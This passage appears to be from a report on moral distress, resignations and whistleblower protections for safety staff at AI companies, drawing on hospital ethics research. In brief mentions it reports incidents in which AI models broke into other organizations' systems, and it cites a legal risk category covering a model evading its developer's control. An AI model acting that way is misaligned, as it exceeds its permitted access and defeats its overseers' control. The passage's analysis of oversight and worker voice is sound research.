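The table rates how clearly each person publicly described the three elements of the narrow definition: a moral judgment, a constraint and strain. The ratings are subjective, and someone with a low rating may have been very distressed but chosen not to write about it.

| Person | Objection | Constraint | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Military contract without binding limits | Senior staff did not answer his proposal | Good |
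| Leike | Safety research had too low a priority | Leaders controlled the computing power | Good |
| Liguori | Military contracts and the AI race | No say over contracts, fear of reprisal | Partial |
| Robinson | Too little care over dangerous systems | Pace of launches | Partial |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | Company's choice of business model | Partial |
| Sharma | Values did not govern actions | Pressures he did not specify | Unclear |
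| Brundage | Too little freedom to publish | Publication review | Weak |
| Coxon | The race to superintelligence | Competition between developers | Weak |

Only two of the eight fit well. Turner is the clearest case because he tried to do something specific, described what stopped him, and found that he couldn't go on working. Leike's "breaking point" referred to his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, so it is weaker evidence of how he felt.

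Liguori's shame at working for Google fits Campbell and colleagues' broad definition better. Coxon may have felt the same way, but the parts of his announcement that news reports quote are about danger to the public, not his own feelings.

Several of these people were unhappy for a long time before they left. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for "quite some time". Kokotajlo had thought about leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired its chief executive, and he regrets not leaving sooner. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Kirsch called himself "incredibly ashamed" when Google signed the Pentagon contract in April. He left in October. This pattern is consistent with the crescendo model, but people also delay resigning because of visas, unfinished projects or shares they cannot yet sell.

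Turner and Liguori both stopped work well before they formally left. If this is common, a company could lose its objectors' contributions months before any of them appear in its attrition figures.

### The employers' replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike on X that the company had a lot more to do on safety and promised to do it. OpenAI told reporters that it supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry. After Robinson's essay, a spokesperson said that the company was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. This was the most specific of the replies and addressed the testing failure Robinson had written about, but not his complaint about the pace of launches.

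Gizmodo asked Anthropic about Sharma's departure and got no answer before publishing. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately when the Associated Press asked about Coxon. Companies often refuse to discuss individual employees, so silence is not evidence that a complaint was accurate.

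Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, gives employees channels to raise concerns safely, and forbids retaliation. Liguori said that people at Google were afraid of reprisals, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing the company for the rest of her life. Turner took his concern as far as the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and complains that it had no effect. In its reply, Google didn't say whether employees' concerns ever change a decision.

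### Disbanded teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, almost immediately after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a committee to advise on important safety and security decisions.

When Brundage left five months later, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team as well. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and some projects went to a new team, Mission Alignment. Another policy researcher left soon afterward, telling colleagues there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for that kind of work. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026.

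OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from the company's models, survived but lost its first two heads. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned the first, Aleksander Mądry, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then stepped down.

Disbanding a safety team doesn't necessarily end its work, and researchers who join a product team might even have more influence over the product. But they lose a manager whose main job is to argue for their work. They also lose colleagues who do the same job, and clinical ethics consultants named such colleagues as a major source of support. It is hard to say whether closing teams makes people leave. The leaders of Superalignment resigned before OpenAI closed the team, so in that case the departures may have caused the closure.

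### Kokotajlo's estimate and the 2026 headcount

The best-known figure on attrition comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He described the departures as people "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

If 14 of 30 people left in the first eight months of 2024, the departure rate was 47 percent. To judge whether this is unusual, we need to know what share of other employees left over the same period. The nearest available comparison is a 2025 estimate by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, of the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

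OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67 percent means that about 18 percent of staff leave per year, assuming a constant rate. At that rate, about 4 of the 30 safety researchers would have left in eight months, but 14 did. Even if turnover had been twice as high in 2024, the expected number would be about 7. Ordinary turnover therefore probably doesn't explain all the departures.

Moral distress doesn't necessarily explain the rest. Two prominent leaders resigned and the company closed their team, which could have led people to leave who would otherwise have stayed. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he relied partly on what he heard from others, and he acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder among the departures Goldman lists, moved to Anthropic and said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.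 Measuring departures from just before a wave of resignations also produces a high rate, though the same team might have lost almost nobody the year before.

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate of how many safety staff work at four AI companies, though not of how many leave. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* calls the estimate rough. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, while reports put xAI's team at two or three people.

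Kokotajlo's figure of 16 counts only people working on the long-term risks of AGI. Olson's figure of 200, from a year and a half later, covers an undefined category that may include people who test current models or deal with misuse. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200. The definition of safety staff also affects any departure rate. If 20 people leave, the rate is 10 percent for a staff of 200 and 20 percent for a staff of 100.

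Most departures of safety staff probably attract no attention. If 15 percent of the 373 safety staff left each year, which would not be a high rate, about 56 would leave, or roughly one a week. Only three of the eight people discussed here were safety staff who left in 2026. Those who resign publicly may well be more distressed than the rest, or simply more willing to write about it.

For the same reason, a growing number of resignation letters would not show that conditions are getting worse. Mentat notes a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. A safety team that doubles in size will have twice as many departures at the same attrition rate. Growth can also hide attrition, since a team that loses 50 people and hires 60 looks as if it is doing well.

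### Offers, shares and ordinary turnover

Other AI researchers change jobs often. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, covers prominent researchers outside safety who left. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, had left for competitors, while other employees were resigning over the Pentagon contract. The chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to form a startup. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to quit over the contract. A simple count of departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 would include both protest resignations and these career moves.

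Safety staff get attractive offers too. In February 2026, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job it had advertised at $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). That person stayed in AI safety, as did Leike, who joined Anthropic to work on alignment within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

A move like Leike's can still be a response to moral distress. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic recruit researchers. Moving relieves the distress only if the new employer differs on whatever caused it. Coxon worked at both companies and concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

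Wealth from shares could either encourage or delay resignations. Employees who have sold shares for several million dollars can afford to resign over a moral objection, or to retire for other reasons, while those whose shares will be worth far more after a stock market listing have a strong reason to wait. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing for a listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. If many employees leave after these listings, moral distress will be only one possible explanation, and some may have wanted to leave for years.

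People can also leave because they have finished what they came to do, as both Brundage and Sharma said they had. They may have been sincere, or they may have been polite to colleagues they liked, and readers can't tell which from a public letter. Outsiders tend to come up with their own theories. One former OpenAI researcher later said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies were not.

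An AI company could answer many of these questions from its own records. It would need to identify its safety staff at the start of a year, count how many had left the team or the company by the end, and do the same for other researchers with similar pay and experience. It could also record where people went, to distinguish those who joined another developer's safety team from those who left safety work. If staff completed the Moral Distress Thermometer at the start of the year, the company could see whether the most distressed people were the ones who left.

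## Evidence on whether internal objections are voiced and heeded

Company records can show how many safety staff leave, but not whether those who stay raise objections or whether anyone listens to them. A safety team with low attrition may be effective, but its members may also have stopped objecting, or may keep objecting without changing any decisions. Researchers have studied this more directly in hospitals, by asking nurses whether they are afraid to speak up and ethics consultants whether clinicians follow their advice.

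### Fear of retaliation

A nurse who requests an ethics consultation may anger the physician in charge. In *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?*, Danis and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,215 nurses and social workers in four American states. The researchers scored from 1 to 7 how likely each person thought retaliation was, then tested whether those who thought it more likely made fewer requests.

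Of the 602 people who said they had access to a consultation service, 17 (2.8 percent) had experienced retaliation and 55 (9.1 percent) had seen it happen to colleagues. Another 182 (30.2 percent) had no experience of it but considered it a realistic fear. About half did not think it was a problem.

The 2.8 percent probably understates the risk of asking for a consultation, because its denominator includes people who never asked for one. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the 602 people had asked, the 17 cases would be about 11 percent of those who asked.

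Danis and colleagues concluded that fear was not associated with fewer requests, but their results are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The estimated odds of requesting a consultation were 36 percent lower with fear (odds ratio 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.89). If the odds ratio compares fearful with unafraid staff, and 30 percent of unafraid staff request consultations, the share among fearful staff could be anywhere from 9 to 45 percent. The result for how often people made requests was equally imprecise.

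The survey could also have understated how much fear deters people from making requests, because those who suffered retaliation after a request would be both fearful and counted as requesters.

People at AI companies have similar reasons to worry. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues may be unable to tell which account is right, so the case could make them more cautious even if OpenAI's is accurate.

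### Moral courage

Moral courage is the willingness to act on one's principles despite expecting to suffer for it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Moral courage level of nurses*, combined 17 studies of 7,718 nurses, most of them in China. The nurses rated how well 21 statements described them, for a total between 21 and 105. In the 11 studies that reported totals, the average was 78.9, which the researchers call medium to high. These ratings may be too high, because most people would like to think they are brave and the studies did not check whether the nurses had actually spoken up.

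The paper also contains a statistical error. It reports no more variation between the studies than chance would produce, but their averages ranged from 70.5 among junior nurses in Harbin to 90.5 among psychiatric nurses in Henan, and every sample had more than 200 people. The researchers seem to have used each study's standard deviation, which measures how much individual nurses differ, instead of its standard error, which measures how precisely the study estimated the average. Repeating the calculation with this mistake reproduces their average and confidence interval exactly. Self-rated courage therefore varies much more between groups of nurses than the paper suggests.

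In the two studies that asked about resigning, nurses who had thought about it averaged 79.5, and those who had not averaged 82.4. A rough correction of the error suggests that this gap is probably not due to chance, but the gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Nurse managers differed more from their staff, averaging 90.2 compared with 80.2. Hospitals may promote braver nurses, but having some authority also makes it easier to be brave. If authority explains much of the gap, an employer that wants more objections might do better to give people more standing than to train them to be courageous.

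All 17 studies surveyed nurses only once, so they can't show whether courageous nurses change more decisions or stay longer. To find out, researchers would have to record objections as nurses make them, then check whether the patient's treatment changed and which nurses left.

### Whether clinicians follow ethics consultants' advice

Speaking up is part of a clinical ethics consultant's job, so consultants' experience is more informative about whether anyone acts on an objection. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* describes interviews that Will Schupmann, a UCLA sociology doctoral student, conducted with 31 consultants in 2021. Some received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to them. Others received very few and had trouble getting clinicians to follow their recommendations. At some hospitals, physicians tended to follow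 risk managers instead.

Some consultants never got the chance to advise because senior staff discouraged people from calling them. One department chair told clinicians never to call the ethics service. A group of nurses had wanted to call earlier, but the attending physician discouraged them. Another nurse reported inadequate informed consent and then feared being fired. Danis and colleagues counted requests, but such a count would include the nurses' delayed call even if it came too late to affect the patient's treatment.

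Consultants also held back. One thought about taking a concern to the chief medical officer but worried that the attending physician would not call again. This may have been sensible, since a consultant whom nobody calls can't help patients. But a consultant who always holds back will keep being called without ever challenging anyone. Safety staff face the same temptation if product teams can choose whether to consult them.

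Clinicians have reasons for not requesting ethics consultations. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centers about disagreements over life-sustaining treatment. Those who saw little use in ethics committees said that consultations took too long, might not produce a clear answer, and led only to advice that nobody had to follow. Even if an ethicist recommended a do-not-resuscitate order, a clinician could ignore the recommendation and perform CPR. Some also thought that the committee mainly protected the hospital from liability.

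The complaint about enforcement comes from the people whom enforcement would constrain. Advisers with no power may lose influence when someone overrules them, and again when colleagues decide that asking them is a waste of time. However, some consultants in Schupmann's interviews had a great deal of influence despite having no formal power to decide. They gained that influence by building relationships with physicians, which takes time, so a hospital that keeps losing its consultants would also keep losing the influence they had built.

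These interviews don't show how often clinicians follow ethics advice. That rate would be easy to misread, because a consultant could achieve a perfect record by recommending only what the team already wanted. Jordan Potter, who directs ethics at a health network in Indianapolis, told Kusterbeck that some people expect a consultation to rubber-stamp their plan. A better measure would count the cases in which the consultant disagreed with the team's plan and the team then changed it.

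### Public warnings from current AI employees

In July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make the technology advance faster than people can understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this progress if necessary. The statement had more than 1,100 signatures at first and over 1,300 by September.

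Most of the signers probably don't work on safety. Even if all 373 or so safety staff in Parmy Olson's estimate had signed, more than 900 signatures would have come from other people. Some of those people could be safety staff at companies Olson didn't count, such as Meta.

The letter is weak evidence that employees can safely object to their employers' decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so junior employees there who signed were agreeing with their company's leaders. The signers also didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, that they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

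In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an earlier and much more confrontational letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that their companies' confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The second letter had 1,300 signatures, but its signatories asked for something that their leaders also wanted, so the increase doesn't show that employees have become more willing to challenge their companies.

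The July letter's effect is unclear. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to growing staff concern, while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The Associated Press described the pauses more narrowly, as covering some evaluations. The break-ins would have been a strong reason to pause even without the letter. OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. This did not contradict the letter, but it shows how little the letter committed anyone to do.

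On September 29, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The letter may have encouraged the accord, but the timing alone is poor evidence that it did.

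Two Anthropic team leads took a bigger risk that month when they publicly supported much of Jacob Coxon's resignation statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, and that employees in more senior positions are more worried. He said companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

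These posts show that at least two people at Anthropic could criticize the company's position in public without resigning first. They are less informative about what a junior employee could safely say, since both men hold senior jobs and would be hard to replace. They also do not show that Anthropic changed a decision because of what its team leads believe.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

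Staff can report concerns inside the company or to a government instead of posting them on social media. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, September 2025) now requires the largest developers to let employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents report dangers to the company anonymously. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

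A monthly update would at least have spared someone like Alex Turner from waiting for a reply that never came, but the company can still use each update to say that it has decided to do nothing.

Anonymity may also be weak in practice. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, notes that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify whoever made a report. In a small safety team, the subject of a report might be enough to identify its author. Employees can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this law if the company retaliated.

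SB 53 also protects reports to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Suppose that a company cuts a safety researcher's four-week test to four days:

- If the company's published safety framework promised the full test, cutting it short may break the law. Any employee can report that.
- If the framework promised nothing, the researcher must be one of the employees responsible for serious safety incidents. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.
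- If the researcher posts the test results online, SB 53 does not explicitly protect them, even in an emergency.

Few of the objections in the public resignations would meet these conditions. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which probably rules out most complaints about Google's Pentagon contract. Advertising in ChatGPT and limits on publishing research are not catastrophic risks.

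Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. It is also unclear which companies the law covers, because it applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. That same month, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, named Google and Anthropic as well. Employees who have to work out whether the law applies before they report a danger may well decide to keep quiet.

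If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This would help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive, where each side gives a different reason. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue.

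The United States has no comparable federal law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing federal protections cover government employees or particular kinds of private-sector wrongdoing, and that AI safety warnings generally fall under neither. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

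By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). AI employees would benefit only if the final version includes the amendment.

European protection is newer than California's. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose AI models can report violations of the EU's AI Act through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission should tell them what it has done within three months of the report, or six in exceptional cases. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have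 also protected them from retaliation.

| | California | US federal proposals | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can report | Employees | Employees, plus contractors under the defense bill amendment | Anyone professionally connected to the developer |
| What they can report | Violations of law, and catastrophic risks if safety is part of their job | Substantial and specific dangers | Violations of the AI Act |
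| Published figures on use | None until 2027 at the earliest | Not applicable | None on the Commission's page about the tool |

Nobody outside these governments yet knows how many AI employees have used the channels. California's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employees' reports every year starting in January 2027. A large number of reports could mean either that developers have become more dangerous or that employees have started to trust the system, while a small number could mean that companies fix problems internally or that employees are afraid to report them.

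The law also does much more to protect people who object than to make anyone act on their objections. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law. The attorney general's office will need staff who can judge whether a technical warning is sound. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert.

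### Leaving or staying

Coxon left Anthropic to warn the public, while Hubinger and Marks gave much the same warning and stayed. The case for leaving is that an internal objection reaches only a few managers, who are free to ignore it, while a public resignation can reach millions. Resigning also requires a sacrifice, which makes the warning more credible. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with the posts and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. About a week later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more broadly willing to regulate AI.

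None of this shows that Coxon's exit changed a decision. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, and lawmakers had other reasons to worry, including the break-ins over the summer. Coxon's reach was also exceptional, so someone who resigns hoping for a similar response will probably be disappointed. They will lose access to new test results, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from describing the old ones, as Mrinank Sharma found when he left Anthropic.

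Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is better evidence that an exit can change what a company does. He risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize OpenAI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company backed down after the story reached the press. The change concerned what former employees could say, not how OpenAI tested its products. The demand was also specific, and OpenAI could meet it without giving up much. Shaming the company into delaying a profitable model would have been much harder.

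People who stay face a different objection, that they lend credibility to decisions they oppose. A company with a respected safety team can tell customers and regulators that experts have examined its models, even if it ignored what those experts said. The hospital interviews give this argument some support. Some clinicians believed that ethics committees existed to protect the hospital from liability. If they were right, a committee is useful to the hospital whatever it advises. Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff the argument that no rival would be as responsible, which would be much harder to make if the people known for caring about safety had left.

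Staff can reduce this problem by disagreeing in public. After Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, nobody could reasonably treat his job there as a sign that it did. The same remark from an outsider would have been easier to dismiss. Coxon's warning was more convincing because two people with current knowledge of the company confirmed it. But few employees have the seniority to disagree publicly, and those who object only in private don't correct the impression that they approve.

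The effect of a resignation also depends on who replaces the person who leaves. If the most determined objectors resign and the company hires people who are more comfortable with its plans, it will get fewer warnings but can still say it has a safety team. If it can't find a replacement, it may lose tests it needs. The clinical and AI sources give no evidence on which outcome is more common.

The argument for staying is strongest when objections sometimes work. A safety researcher who raises ten serious objections a year and changes the outcome of one in twenty would alter a decision every two years on average. That could be worth staying for if the decision were whether to release a dangerous model, but not if it were how to word a report. Some of Schupmann's consultants had far more influence than this, and others had almost none. Safety staff who have had no effect for several years have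 little reason to expect the next year to be different, unless their manager or their authority has changed. Resigning publicly makes most sense for them if they can describe a specific problem that outsiders could press the company to fix.

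## What the clinical evidence suggests for keeping safety staff at AI companies

No published study appears to have tested a way of keeping safety staff at an AI company. Any advice therefore has to be based on research in hospitals, and how far that research applies depends on how similar the jobs are.

### How far the comparison holds

Nurses, ethics consultants and safety staff all have a duty to object and little power to decide. The findings about powerlessness and ethical climate depend on this rather than on anything medical. *Clinicians' Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress* (Brender, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 122 clinicians and administrators at four hospitals on the American West Coast. Intensive care physicians felt powerless when surgeons and oncologists controlled the treatment, much as nurses did when physicians controlled it.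 Rank seems to matter less than whether somebody else makes the decision, so safety staff may resemble nurses despite their seniority and pay.

Clinical research professionals, who help run trials of new treatments, may be a closer match than nurses. In *Investigating Moral Distress in Clinical Research Professionals*, interviewees described powerlessness and fear of retribution. One worried that the physician in charge of a trial was missing problems while signing off on full examinations, and quietly began questioning patients beforehand. The study describes this kind of workaround as unsustainable, and quitting was another frequent response. A safety researcher who runs extra tests at night because the official ones are too short is using much the same workaround.

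Some ethics consultants left over poor conditions, but high pay makes safety staff less likely to do so. Shares that employees can't yet sell may also keep distressed people in their jobs, so low attrition before a stock market listing is weak evidence that staff are content. Paying people more may not make up for ignoring them. *Instruments to measure nurses' intention-to-stay in the profession*, a literature review, lists one study of a new pay structure and one of a career ladder. Neither found a significant effect on nurses' intention to leave, though both studies were small.

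Safety staff can also find other work more easily than nurses can. In *The Nursing Practice Environment and Job Satisfaction, Intention to Leave, and Burnout*, 40 percent of primary care nurses intended to leave, but 77 percent thought it would be difficult to find another acceptable nursing job. Some presumably stay for that reason. Wanting to leave therefore probably predicts leaving better among safety staff than among nurses, for whom it is a fairly weak predictor, and AI companies may have less time to respond.

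Secrecy at AI companies makes the findings on isolation more relevant. Ethics consultants who worked alone relied on colleagues at other hospitals, but a safety researcher may not be allowed to describe a problem even to someone on another project. It also weakens the case for discussion groups and peer support, because these work only if people can talk fairly freely.

A nurse who refuses to do something unsafe can point out that they could lose their license for doing it, and a manager has to take that seriously. Safety researchers aren't licensed, so fear of retaliation could deter them from refusing more than it deters nurses. Ethics consultants don't need a license either, so their experience is the better guide on this point.

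The findings on futile treatment carry over badly to AI safety staff, because nurses watch the patient suffer, while the harms that safety staff worry about are uncertain and in the future. But *Addressing clinician moral distress*, an evaluation from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that clinical uncertainty and actions taken in anticipation of the disease both contributed to moral distress. Distance from the harm might even make moral residue worse. In the crescendo model, a nurse's distress drops when the patient leaves, whereas a released AI model may stay in use for a year without the evaluator ever learning whether their warning was right. This is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

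The most serious difference is that some safety staff reject their employer's whole purpose. The nearest parallel in the interviews by Brender and colleagues is a physician's complaint about a former chief executive who had said publicly that the hospital didn't let people die. A hospital can change that attitude without changing its purpose. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, objected to the race to build superintelligence, and nothing in the research on staffing or ethical climate suggests how to keep someone with that objection. An employer could change its plans or try to persuade the person, but treating the objection as a well-being problem would be a mistake.

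### Eight measures and the evidence for them

In the table below, "tested" means researchers introduced a measure among health workers and compared results. "Observed" means people who already work under the measure report a benefit. "Inferred" means the case for the measure rests on what seems to cause distress, not on a direct study of the measure. The costs and likely failures are judgments about AI companies.

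| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to trigger an outside review or delay a release | Review: tested, inconclusive. Delay: inferred | Reviewers' time and later launches | Staff are afraid to use it, or executives always override it |
| Written answers to objections | Inferred | A few hours of a decision-maker's time | Stock replies drafted by lawyers |
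| Committed staff and computing power | Staff: tested, no clear effect on staying. Computing: inferred | Salaries and computing time that product teams want | Executives take the resources back before a big launch |
| Clear roles | Observed | Little money | Executives bypass the agreed process |
| Paired or rotating reviewers with time off | Observed | Extra staff | Rotation removes the person who knows the problem best |
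| Peer contact across companies | Tested inside one clinic, otherwise inferred | Staff time and legal advice | Secrecy leaves little to discuss |
| Consultation service | Tested, small effect | Trained consultants with time for it | Nobody carries out the plans |
| Resilience training | Tested, unclear effect on moral distress | Staff time | The employer offers it instead of changing anything |

### Outside review

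An outside review brings in someone who doesn't report to the product team and has enough standing to question its plan. *Palliative Care Consultation Policy Change and Its Effect on Nurses' Moral Distress* is the only direct test of a similar right to request one in a hospital, and its results were mixed. But staff value the right. An intensive care nurse told Brender and colleagues that nurses at one hospital used to avoid calling the ethics service because they were scared of physicians yelling at them. Nurses there no longer need a physician's permission to call. A palliative care physician at another hospital said a request from a nurse sometimes prompts a conversation the team needed to have.

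A review can also start automatically, so nobody has to risk asking for it. *What Is the Role of Ethics Consultation in the Moral Habitability* (Austin, 2017) suggests that a hospital could require an ethics review once a patient has spent 30 days in intensive care. At one of the hospitals Brender and colleagues visited, nurses had introduced a score for the risk of an ethical dilemma, and high scores went to the senior physicians. An AI company could similarly require a review whenever a model passes a set threshold on a dangerous-capability test or a team cuts its planned testing time by more than half.

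Automatic reviews may improve decisions without relieving staff distress. The automatic palliative care consultations that Piscitello and colleagues studied did not change nurses' distress, although patients with do-not-resuscitate orders had shorter stays. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration* reported a better result for staff. Palliative care and newborn intensive care teams met weekly to discuss high-risk babies, whose prognosis was often uncertain, and moral distress fell significantly. This was a before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall. If the difference between the two results is real, it may be because staff took part in the weekly discussions. That would be a reason to include the safety evaluator when outside reviewers discuss a model.

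Palliative care specialists already work in the hospital, but a reviewer of an unreleased AI model needs secure access, a confidentiality agreement and enough computing power to run tests. A company would have to arrange all of this before anyone objects, so that the reviewer can start work before the model goes on sale.

### The case against a veto

An employer has good reasons not to let safety staff block a release permanently. Executives answer to the board, the shareholders and the courts, and must weigh a product's dangers against its benefits and what competitors will do. A safety evaluator usually studies only the dangers. Safety staff with a veto would also have an incentive to overuse it, because people would blame them for a disaster but rarely for blocking a useful product. And a company that gave them a veto might hire people who were unlikely to use it.

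False alarms are another problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes 20 releases a year and one is dangerous. Its evaluators object to 80 percent of dangerous releases and 10 percent of safe ones. On average, they will raise 0.8 correct objections and 1.9 mistaken ones a year, so about 70 percent of their objections will concern safe releases. A veto would block about two safe releases a year. A two-week delay for each objection would add up to a little over five weeks a year and give someone time to find out which objections were right.

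Giving safety staff a veto might not make their job easier. Some ethics consultants found it a burden when clinicians followed whatever they recommended, because the consultants felt as if they were making the decision themselves. Safety staff with a veto might feel less moral distress but more guilt over their own mistakes.

These arguments apply much more strongly to a permanent veto than to a short delay that a named executive can override. The executive keeps the final decision and has to take responsibility for it. Delays would still hurt a company in a close race, and an executive who is determined to launch will override them. A quarterly list of overrides would at least let the board see whether they had become routine.

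### Answering objections in writing

A written answer to an objection makes a decision-maker read it and tells the objector whether they lost the argument or nobody considered it, though it doesn't remove the constraint. Austin argues in an essay that moral distress can ease when staff understand why leaders made a decision and can respond to the reasons, but this is not a research finding. No trial in the evidence gap map by Lang-Illievich and colleagues tested a requirement to reply to objections.

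The most useful evidence comes from a study of 136 restaurants. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) compared how much employees spoke up with how many left, over two time periods. Speaking up went with lower turnover where managers were open to change, took part in higher-level decisions and had access to resources, and with higher turnover where they lacked these things. Restaurant staff and AI researchers have little in common, and the study doesn't prove that managers caused the difference. But it suggests that a company could increase attrition by encouraging objections and sending them to people who can't act on them. Written answers to objections should therefore come from whoever has the power to change the decision.

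A much larger hospital study supports giving staff a say in general. *Magnet4Europe Intervention to Improve Clinician and Patient Well-Being* (Aiken, Sermeus and colleagues) followed 56 European hospitals that volunteered to work toward 77 targets, such as involving nurses in decisions and having a chief nurse whom staff can reach. For each additional 10 percent of the targets that a hospital fully put into practice, the share of nurses who intended to leave fell by about 2.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). At the start, a third of the nurses intended to leave, so this is a modest but worthwhile change.

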